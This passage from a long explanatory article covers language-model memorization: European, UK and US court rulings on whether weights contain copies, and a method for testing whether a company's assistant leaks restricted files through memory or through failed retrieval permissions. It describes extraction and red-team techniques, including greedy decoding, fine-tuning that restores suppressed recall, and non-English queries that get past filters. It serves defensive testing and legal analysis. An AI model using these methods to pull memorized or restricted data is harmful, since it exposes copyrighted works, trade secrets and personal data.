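Publishers disagree about how much retrieval licences are worth. The Brookings commentary, by a co-author of a report on the licensing market, argues that training and retrieval aren't separate markets, because retrieval is useless without a model that learned to write from publishers' work. On this view, a licence that pays only for retrieval leaves publishers unpaid for the earlier training. The commentary calls for explicit consent to training, mandatory disclosure and licensing schemes with rates set by law.

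Others prefer to sell retrieval. Valerie de Naeyer of the publisher DPG Media told Digiday that training deals don't pay well enough and leave too many copyright questions open. Paul Bannister of Raptive, which sells advertising for independent websites, thinks retrieval has an easier business model because a single check for training won't support a publisher five years later. Buttle, speaking for himself in the Reuters Institute's *When it comes to AI companies, publishers have been picking one of two options*, wants news publishers to protect their work as closely as the music industry does. That would also leave fewer open copies for future models to memorize.

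Developers that sign retrieval deals present the content as separate from the model, as with Mensch's module and Microsoft's marketplace, where publishers keep ownership and decide whether to take part. That is accurate for new articles, but when an article is old and widely copied, the developer is selling access to a model that may already contain the text, and the retrieval fee doesn't cover that use. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (Lemley and Cooper, 2026) describes how developers facing lawsuits in the US defend the copying involved in training as fair use. If the developers are right, they needed no licence for that copying, though a court could still treat an article the model recites differently.

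## Do courts treat memorized text in the weights as a copy?

The newspaper's retrieval licence covers the archive in the operator's search index. If the model has also memorized the famous investigation from a repost, and the law treats the weights as a copy, the operator holds two copies of the article but has permission for only one.

Copyright restricts the making of copies, whether or not anyone reads them. Lemley and Cooper explain that under US law, a copy in the weights would infringe even if the model never output it, unless the developer had a defence. Anyone who duplicated the model would make another copy, so a company that downloads an open-weight model to its own server could infringe before anyone queries it. An operator that rents access to a vendor's model doesn't hold the weights, so this part of the risk falls mainly on the vendor.

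Even a few memorized paragraphs could count as a copy if they contain more than a trivial amount of the author's own expression. Remedies can go beyond damages. In its suit against Microsoft and OpenAI, The New York Times asked the court to order the destruction of all GPT models that incorporate its work.

### Munich: the lyrics are in the model

GEMA, the German collecting society for songwriters and composers, sued two OpenAI companies over the lyrics of nine songs. On 11 November 2025, the Munich Regional Court upheld GEMA's claims for an injunction, information and damages, according to Taylor Wessing's *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025). The court rejected a separate claim that ChatGPT had violated songwriters' personality rights by attributing altered lyrics to them.

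Both sides agreed that OpenAI had trained on the lyrics. ChatGPT reproduced large parts of them in response to simple requests, such as a question about the refrain of a named song. The court concluded that the model must have stored the lyrics in a retrievable form, because they were too long and complex for the match to be a coincidence. As Bird & Bird's *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court (GEMA v OpenAI)* explains, the court rejected OpenAI's argument that GEMA had to identify which data in the model made up each song.

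According to Okoń's *Memorization of Copyrighted Works by AI Models Under EU Law*, the court found that memorizing the lyrics in the weights was a reproduction, and that showing them to users was both another reproduction and a communication to the public. A filter that blocked every recited lyric would therefore have prevented only the infringement from showing lyrics to users.

OpenAI also couldn't rely on the EU's exception for text and data mining, which lets developers copy lawfully accessible works for automated analysis. According to MediaLaws' *GEMA v OpenAI*, the court held that the copy in the model was neither temporary nor limited to what the analysis required. Open Future's *GEMA v OpenAI* reads the judgment as still allowing training under the exception, provided it doesn't lead to memorization. That condition would be hard to meet, because developers can't reliably predict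 which texts a model will memorize, and Lemley and Cooper doubt that anyone can eliminate memorization entirely.

The judgment is under appeal, but the same court has extended its reasoning to music. In a 2026 case against the song generator Suno, the company objected that GEMA had provoked the matching outputs. Conventus Law reports that the court distinguished suggestive prompts, which push a model towards a particular result, from repeating an identical prompt, which leaves the probabilities unchanged. Once the court had ruled out chance and suggestive prompting, it accepted one matching output per work as sufficient proof.

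That is a reasonable way to prove memorization if the match is long, and it would help a newspaper that extracted its article from a model once in several hundred attempts. But it doesn't show how easily an ordinary user could get the same text, and some scholars think that should matter.

### London: no copy in the model

A week before the Munich judgment, the English High Court decided *Getty Images v Stability AI*, a case about the image generator Stable Diffusion. During the trial, Getty had dropped its claim about training because it had no evidence that the training took place in the UK. It still argued that the model was an "infringing copy" of its photographs, and that Stability had imported and distributed it.

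In Getty's case against Stability AI, the judge, Joanna Smith, accepted that an infringing copy could be intangible, such as software. But on the evidence, the weights had never contained or stored Getty's works, according to Adde (2026) in *Getty Images v Stability AI*. Stability had copied the photographs while making the model, but that did not make the model an infringing copy, according to the passage quoted in Mondaq's *Getty fails in the UK courts in its secondary copyright infringement claims*.

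The two courts may disagree less about the law than their rulings suggest. GEMA showed the Munich court that simple prompts produced long matches. Mondaq's *German and UK courts diverge on whether AI models infringe copyright* points out that Getty presented no similar evidence of near-identical images. An English judge who saw a language model reproduce a newspaper article might well find that its weights contained a copy.

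Getty received permission in December 2025 to argue on appeal that an "infringing copy" doesn't require anyone to have made an actual copy (Tobitt, 2025). The Court of Appeal was due to hear the case in November 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions* (2026). If Getty wins, a model might count as an infringing copy because of how the developer trained it, even if it has memorized nothing.

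Even then, the location of the weights would matter. Stability distributed the downloadable version of its model in the UK, but the weights behind its web version are on servers abroad. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2026), the web version would presumably not infringe. A newspaper could then have a claim against a developer that offers its weights for download in the UK, but not against one that serves the same model to British readers from a foreign data center.

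### Luxembourg: retrieval as a separate use

The Munich court expected the EU's Court of Justice to clarify some of these questions in *Like Company v Google*, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory. Like Company, a Hungarian publisher, claims that Google used its articles to train Gemini and to answer users' questions.

The Court may not provide that clarification. In November 2026, Advocate General Szpunar advised it not to answer the two questions about training (*Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, 2026). The Court's press release (CJEU, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia*, 2026) gives two reasons: there is no evidence that Google trained Gemini on these articles, and training isn't an "online use" of them, which is what the special right of press publishers covers. The opinion isn't binding, but the Court often follows such advice. If it does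 here, the German appeal court will probably have to rule on memorized lyrics without the Court's guidance.

Szpunar still gave a provisional view on training. He thinks it involves copying but, according to Cornelißen (2026) in *EuGH-Gutachten*, also thinks the text and data mining exception usually permits this if the developer has lawful access. This requirement rules out obviously illegal sources such as pirate libraries.

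He is less favorable to developers on retrieval. He considers RAG an online use of press articles, and thinks a chatbot that retrieves and reuses them in real time can infringe the publisher's rights in some circumstances. A European publisher might therefore have a stronger claim over a live search than over training on the same article. Permission for one use would not settle whether the operator is allowed the other.

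### How much must a model store?

Lemley and Cooper report that no US court has decided whether a model contains a copy of a work it memorized. Courts have mostly rejected the broader claim that a model is automatically an unlawful adaptation of everything in its training data. The judge in *Kadrey v. Meta* called that theory "nonsensical".

Cooper and Grimmelmann (2024), in *The Files are in the Computer*, argue that a model that has memorized a work contains a copy of it. They compare it to a jukebox that contains a record even though it plays it only half the time someone presses the button. Since a language model gives some tiny probability to every possible text, they add the condition that the probability of a near-exact copy must be too high for coincidence.

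Okoń describes this as the prevailing view among German and international scholars. Leistner and Antoine disagree, arguing that memorization isn't reproduction because nobody can identify a particular work within the weights. Wolters Kluwer's *Copyright in Formaldehyde*, a two-part critique of the Munich judgment, similarly contrasts the weights with a search index. The index stores real copies, whereas GEMA's evidence about the weights came from ChatGPT's outputs.

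This objection is weak when a model recites a long text. The prompts that got Llama 3.1 70B to recite *Harry Potter* contained almost none of the novel, so the rest must have come from the weights, even if nobody can identify which weights encode a given page.

Lemley and Cooper agree that such a model has memorized the book, but they don't think technical memorization will always satisfy the legal definition of a copy. US law requires a work to be "fixed" in an object, in a form stable enough for someone to perceive or reproduce it. They expect courts to find a copy only when the work is straightforward to extract.

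Lemley and Cooper's reasoning depends on how much a user has to supply. A user needs only a stored file's name to open it. Microsoft Word contains every letter in *Hamlet*, but a user would have to write the play to get it out, so Word doesn't contain a copy. A model that outputs a novel when given its opening line is close to the stored file. Repeated attempts to extract *Sandman Slim* produced nothing similar to the original, so Lemley and Cooper see no copy of it in any meaningful legal sense.

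Cooper co-wrote both papers, and the second is partly a prediction of what judges will do. Lemley discloses that he formerly represented the defendants in some of the cases they discuss, including *Kadrey* and *Bartz v. Anthropic*.

### An article that takes a thousand attempts

The two views differ most over a text that a model reproduces rarely, but far more often than chance would allow. Lemley and Cooper consider a work that appears once in 1,000 attempts. They ask whether, if that output was already in the model, the other 999 were too. A model can generate more texts than there are atoms in the observable universe, so it can't hold a separate copy of each. On this reasoning, the model creates the work when it generates it.

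But they also give the best reply to this argument. The memorized article might have a probability of one in 1,000, while each of the other 999 outputs has a probability of one in 100 million. Another 1,000 attempts would then probably produce the same article again, along with 999 new texts. This looks a lot like the jukebox, except that retrieval succeeds less often. They still conclude that when extraction takes thousands of attempts, there is probably no copy in the legal sense.

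The number of attempts also depends on how someone uses the model. Suppose the newspaper's investigation is 800 tokens long, and the model gives each correct next token a probability of 99.1%. The chance of getting the whole article by ordinary random sampling is

0.991^800 ≈ 0.0007

or about once in 1,400 attempts. But every correct token is also the most probable one. Someone who sets the model to choose the most probable token each time will get the full article on the first attempt. By one method, extracting the article takes great effort, and by the other, it takes almost none.

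Now suppose the model is certain of every token except ten, and at each of those it gives the correct token a 40% probability and a wrong one 50%. Random sampling would produce the exact article about once in 9,500 attempts, and always choosing the most probable token would never produce it. The model would probably not contain a copy of the exact text under Lemley and Cooper's test, but it would under Cooper and Grimmelmann's. However, if the model returned to the original wording after each mistake, always choosing the most probable token would produce the article with ten wrong tokens. Copyright also covers near-copies, so the article might still be easy to extract in the legal sense.

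Under the "straightforward" test, a model's legal status could therefore change when someone publishes a better extraction method, even if its weights stay the same. Lemley and Cooper accept that the answer will depend on the model, the work and the state of research. They don't say how many attempts are too many, and a court would have to decide whether to count methods that require access to the weights.

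The test would also need a lot of evidence. Lemley and Cooper note that an earlier project used more than a year of GPU time to test Llama models on about 0.1% of the books in one pirated collection. A developer couldn't realistically find every memorized work and license it. A newspaper could test its most widely copied articles, but the results would apply only to those articles and the model tested.

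If a court found that the weights contain no copy of the investigation, the retrieval licence might cover the only copy in the running system. The developer could still have another copy in its stored training data.

### Safeguards and fair use

Fair use is a US defence that allows some copying without permission. Judges weigh the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, how much the defendant copied, and the effect on the market for the original. In 2025, federal judges in California held in *Bartz v. Anthropic* and *Kadrey v. Meta* that training language models on books was fair use.

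Neither ruling involved evidence that a model had reproduced a substantial part of a plaintiff's book. The plaintiffs in *Bartz* didn't allege that Claude had given users infringing copies, and the judge in *Kadrey* emphasized that the plaintiffs had provided too little evidence of harm to their market. Later tests showed that Llama 3.1 70B had memorized part of a book by Ta-Nehisi Coates, one of the *Kadrey* plaintiffs, so a new plaintiff could present very different evidence.

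Safeguards affect this defence because they limit what reaches readers. A filter that stops a model from reciting an article makes the model less useful as a substitute for the newspaper, which is relevant to market harm. The filter also supports the developer's claim that the purpose of the copying is to generate new text. Lemley and Cooper argue that a memorized copy that never appears in the output could be fair use for many of the same reasons as training. One difference is that the model is usually a commercial product or the basis of one, and US courts have given more weight to commercial use since the Supreme Court's 2023 Warhol decision.

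Safeguards might also make the copy too trivial to count as infringement. Courts have excused films that briefly show a work in the background, even in full, because viewers would hardly notice it. Lemley and Cooper suggest that a judge could treat a memorized text likewise if users can't practically get it out of the model. They acknowledge that this would extend existing doctrine and cite a study finding that such arguments usually fail.

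Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues argue that courts have conditioned favorable rulings on adequate safeguards, and that their fine-tuning experiments undermine this premise. The experiments show that recall can return after safety training suppressed it. But most readers don't fine-tune a model on novels, so the results are weaker evidence of market harm than recitation in an ordinary chat would be. They are more relevant to an operator that fine-tunes a vendor's model for its own product.

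The second part of the Wolters Kluwer critique proposes giving safeguards a central role in Europe too. Providers would have to take reasonable precautions, such as using filters and removing duplicates from training data, while users who deliberately extract a work would bear most of the responsibility. Under the Munich judgment, however, good precautions don't excuse a copy already in the weights. The same filter might therefore help a developer defend its model in California but leave the developer liable in Munich.

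### Confidential files and personal data

Copyright is little help to Bob's employer. The company probably owns the copyright in its own pay policy, so it can train a model on the policy without infringing anyone's rights. It may not have permission to train on other documents in its files, such as a consultant's report or licensed journal articles. And copyright protects the policy's wording, not the secret fact that the bonus is 12 percent.

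Trade secret law can protect the fact itself, even in a paraphrase. The information generally has to be valuable because it is secret, and the company has to take reasonable steps to keep it secret. The ACL on the file is evidence of such steps, but it is weaker evidence if the company lets all 3,000 employees question a model trained on the file. The employees' duty of confidentiality would still count in the company's favor. In a trade secret case, who could learn the information matters much more than whether the weights are technically a copy.

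Data protection law matters for files such as a list of employees and their salaries. Under the GDPR, the company needs a lawful basis for training on that list, even if it already has one for storing it in the HR system. The people on the list have rights over their data no matter who owns the document, and correct file permissions don't determine whether the company was allowed to train on it.

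## How can a deployment be tested for this failure?

In a trade secret dispute, Bob's employer might have to show what he could learn from its assistant. The company could use his account to ask the assistant for a figure in the pay policy, but a correct answer could mean either that the permission filter failed or that the model had memorized the figure. The company needs to know which happened, because an administrator can repair the filter without changing the model, while fixing memorization usually requires retraining or separate adapters.

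### Four runs of the same questions

A tester can separate the two causes by asking the same questions under four conditions. The results below are invented, for a set of 200 questions about facts that the company believes appear only in restricted files.

| Condition | Model | Retrieval | Correct answers | Correct answers, second example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authorized user | The company's | On, with HR's permissions | 90% | 90% |
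| Unauthorized user | The company's | On, with Bob's permissions | 34% | 60% |
| Retrieval off | The company's | Off | 33% | 33% |
| Comparison model | Never trained on the restricted files | Off | 12% | 12% |

HR's 90% score shows that the questions can be answered and that the scoring works. If HR scored only 40%, a low score for Bob would be weak evidence of protection. OWASP's *AI security testing*, a guide from a nonprofit that publishes software security advice, similarly recommends checking that controls work in normal use before attacking them.

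The comparison model gets 12% right by guessing or from general knowledge. In the first example, Bob scores 34%, which is 22 points higher. The company's model still scores 33% with retrieval off, so 21 of those 22 points come from the model's memory and about one comes from retrieval. The filter works, but Bob can still get many of the answers because the model has memorized them.

In the second example, Bob scores 60%. The memory leak is the same size, because the two runs without retrieval haven't changed, but retrieval now adds 27 points. The tester should check the logs to see which chunks supplied the extra answers. If they came from the pay policy or an unlabeled copy of it, the permissions failed. If they came from a slide that Bob is allowed to read, the fact was never restricted to HR. Repairing a broken filter would bring his score back to about 34%, and a company might wrongly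 conclude from such a large drop that it had fixed the whole problem.

Jayaraman and colleagues audit separate adapters with a measure called access advantage, which compares only authorized and unauthorized users. It would be 0.56 in the first example and 0.30 in the second, but neither figure would show how much of Bob's score came from memory. The researchers also warn auditors to choose users whose permissions don't overlap, because shared access shrinks the gap and can make a working system look faulty.

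### Where subtraction goes wrong

Comparing scores can miss a retrieval leak, because unrelated text in the prompt can suppress the model's recall. Suppose permitted passages reduce recall from 33% to 20%, while missing labels let through documents that answer another 14% of the questions. Bob would again score 34%, and retrieval would appear not to leak. A fifth run, using the comparison model with Bob's permissions, would expose the leak because that model's score would rise well above 12%.

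The tester can also check retrieval without a language model. OWASP recommends querying the index with different users' credentials and comparing the returned chunks with the source system's ACLs. Under its rule, a retriever that returns a forbidden chunk fails the test even if the model does not use it.

Chance also affects the scores. If the tester treats the runs as unrelated samples of 200 questions, the one-point gap between Bob's score and the score with retrieval off has a margin of error of about nine points. Comparing the runs question by question is more precise. If Bob's account gets 10 questions right that the model misses with retrieval off, and the reverse happens on 8, the margin falls to about four points. Khaderi and colleagues similarly paired their conversations by using the same opening text and random state in every condition.

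The best comparison model starts from the same download as the company's model and goes through the same fine-tuning, minus the restricted files and any drafts or emails that repeat them. Using the original download instead avoids a second fine-tuning run, but that model hasn't been trained on the rest of the fine-tuning data either. If unrestricted files show that the company always sets bonuses in steps of 4 percent, the fine-tuned model will guess bonus figures better than the original, and testers would wrongly conclude that it had memorized the policy.

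### Scoring the answers

The percentages in the table count facts. The same answers also need separate scores for verbatim text and paraphrase, because a system can do well on one measure and badly on another. Liu and colleagues' survey of RAG protection found that a single defense often improves some measures and worsens others. Results can also vary by language, so a company should test in every language its employees use. One filter they cite blocked English attempts to extract text but leaked on 7.5% of Arabic queries and 17.5% of Swahili ones.

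For verbatim text, the tester can look for matching runs of at least 50 tokens, but the counting rules need care. Cooper (2026) points out in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* that the software used to calculate the disputed book-coverage figures counts "don't" as two words. It also marks every occurrence of a matched phrase in a book as covered, even if the model produced the phrase only once.

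A human reader or a judge model has to assess paraphrases, and people should check a sample of the judge model's decisions. For facts, the tester should write the accepted answers in advance, so that "12%" and "twelve percent" both count but a reply listing every figure from 5 to 15 doesn't.

None of these scores should include material the model could have copied from its input. Khaderi and colleagues' rule for a conversation is

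leaks at turn t = items in reply t, minus items in any earlier reply, minus items in the input at turn t

The input includes the question, the retrieved passages and any conversation history the system keeps. The rule counts each item at most once per conversation. It works well for email addresses, but a bare "12" could appear in the input as part of a date, so for facts the tester has to check whether the input states the bonus figure.

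The rule also misses confirmations. If Bob asks "Is it 12 percent?" and the assistant says yes, he has learned something even though the figure was already in his question. The tester can measure this by asking about both true and false figures. A model that agrees with 80% of the true ones and 30% of the false ones is leaking. Agreeing with 80% of both would only show that the model tends to say yes.

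### Documents the model can't have seen

Documents written after the model's last training run can serve as negative controls. They should resemble the restricted files, so a new pay policy is a better control than a press release. With retrieval off, the tester asks the same kinds of questions about them and checks the answers with the same matching software. If the model "recalls" 11% of the facts in policies written last week, guessing produces a rate of roughly 11%.

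A new policy often reuses last year's clauses, which the model may have memorized, so the tester should ask only about new facts and exclude the copied passages from the verbatim score. New documents are useful controls even when the tester has a comparison model, because they test the deployed model itself. Fine-tuning may have made that model better at imitating company documents in general, and testing the original model from before fine-tuning wouldn't reveal that.

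### Conversations, repeated samples and retests

Each question should go through the system that employees use, so that the test measures what they can get from it. OWASP recommends testing with the production model, prompts, tools, permissions and filters. If the company's prompt limits the model to answering from retrieved files, the tester can repeat the runs without that instruction to see how much more the model has memorized.

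Tests should include multi-turn conversations as well as single questions, because conversation history can undo much of retrieval's protection. OWASP advises running single-turn and multi-turn tests separately because safeguards that hold on the first turn may fail by the tenth. A company should also test with its assistant's normal limit on reply length. Khaderi and colleagues limited each reply to 64 tokens, so their test couldn't detect anything the model would have produced after that point.

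The tester should also ask each question several times, because the assistant's replies vary. OWASP wants testers to report how often a failure recurs instead of a single pass or fail. In the example, the tester could report the average accuracy and the share of questions that the model answered correctly at least once in 20 attempts. The comparison model should get the same number of attempts, because repeated guessing also produces correct answers.

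The tests have to be repeated after each fine-tuning run, even if the new training data contains nothing restricted. Cooper describes an experiment in which Javier Rando fine-tuned ChatGPT through OpenAI's public interface and then extracted parts of *New York Times* articles that the model had memorized in earlier training.

Compressing the model is another reason to retest, because rounding the weights can restore text that unlearning suppressed. OWASP says to run security tests regularly, and at least before deployment. Testing need not take a prohibitive amount of compute, since Khaderi and colleagues used 242 GPU-hours on modest hardware for all their experiments on three models.

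### What 300 clean trials prove

Suppose the tester runs 300 trials and finds no leaks. If the true leak rate per trial is p, the chance of a clean result is (1 − p)^300. At p = 1%, that is

0.99^300 ≈ 0.049

A leak rate of 1% or more would therefore produce a clean result less than 5% of the time, and the tester can report a 95% upper bound of about 1%. In general, n clean trials give an upper bound of

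p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The tester needs about 30,000 trials without a leak to lower the upper bound on the leak rate to one in 10,000. A single leak in 300 trials raises the bound to about 1.6%.

A 1% bound may be too loose for a company whose employees ask 30,000 questions a day, even though most of those questions don't concern restricted files.

The trials also have to be independent. The ten turns of a conversation affect one another, so 30 conversations of ten turns count as 30 trials, and the bound is then 9.5%. Asking one question 300 times gives a bound for that question only. To learn about restricted files in general, the tester should draw questions at random from many documents and topics.

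The bound applies only to questions like the ones tested, so it doesn't cover a determined attacker, who would try unusual wordings and use each reply to choose the next one. A prompt that leaks the bonus every time could exist even if none of the 300 test questions resembled it.

Persistence alone can also be enough to cause a leak. At a leak rate of 1%, about the highest that the clean result leaves plausible, another 300 attempts would very probably produce one. To test for this, the company can give a skilled tester a fixed amount of time, money and access, and report those limits with the result. Cooper considers cost an important part of any claim about extraction. If the tester finds nothing, the company still can't put a percentage on how often a more skilled attacker would succeed.

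### Testing a vendor's model

A company that fine-tunes a vendor's model through its interface can still use the four conditions, because the vendor's original model can serve as the comparison. Testing is harder when the vendor may have used a document in its own training. Khaderi and colleagues note that their method doesn't work on models with undocumented training data, since a tester has to know that the model trained on the documents.

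Extraction is the best evidence in this case. If the vendor's model produces a long passage that isn't in the prompt and has no public source, the tester can conclude without a comparison model that the model memorized it. Memorized facts are harder to confirm because a correct answer could be a guess, but the model's accuracy on questions about documents from after its training cutoff gives a rough baseline.

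Suppose, with invented numbers again, that the vendor's model answers 33% of questions about a publisher's older articles and 14% of questions about new ones. The older questions might just be easier. The publisher can check by putting both sets to a model whose training ended before any of the articles appeared. If that model scores 13% and 11%, the older set is about 2 points easier, and

(33 − 14) − (13 − 11) = 17 points

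remain unexplained. Some of the 17 may come from other newspapers' reports of the same events. This is a smaller problem for a confidential pay policy than for news.

If the vendor's product has no way to turn off retrieval, the tester can create an account with no access to any documents, so that the search returns nothing. This doesn't work if the assistant also searches the web and nobody can turn that off. In that case, the tester can report that a user without access got the answer, but not whether the model remembered it. Vendors can also replace a model without changing the product's name, so the report should give the test date and the exact model version.

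### What official guidance covers

OWASP recommends that testers query the index as different users and try to reconstruct text from stored embeddings. It also recommends that they restrict or delete a document, then check that the change reaches the index and any cache. Testers should report any source they didn't test as a finding, according to the same guidance.

There is much less guidance on testing for memorized data. OWASP's procedure for testing prompts includes attempts to extract sensitive data that came from training, user input or retrieved documents. One example test asks the model for John's phone number and flags any series of digits in the reply. This detects a possible leak, but it can't show whether the model memorized the number, retrieved it or made it up.

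OWASP has a separate testing guide that lists membership inference and inversion attacks, which try to reconstruct training data. Those tests cover only the model, so a company would also have to test the retrieval system.

Other guidance recognizes both routes but doesn't describe how to distinguish them. OWASP's *LLM02:2025 Sensitive Information Disclosure* lists careless inclusion of data in training as a cause of leaks. It recommends cleaning training data and limiting access, but gives no way to measure what a model has memorized. The 2026 edition of OWASP's risk ranking places sensitive information disclosure second and gives weaknesses in embeddings their own entry, according to SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*. OWASP (2026) maps that edition to guidance from NIST, the US standards agency. Android Developers' *Prevent sensitive information disclosure*,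 Google's advice for app makers, covers data from both the training set and user sessions, and tells developers to try to make the model reveal it.

A company that runs OWASP's retrieval tests will probably find a broken filter if it has one. It would need to add the runs with retrieval off and with a comparison model to find out what its model has memorized.
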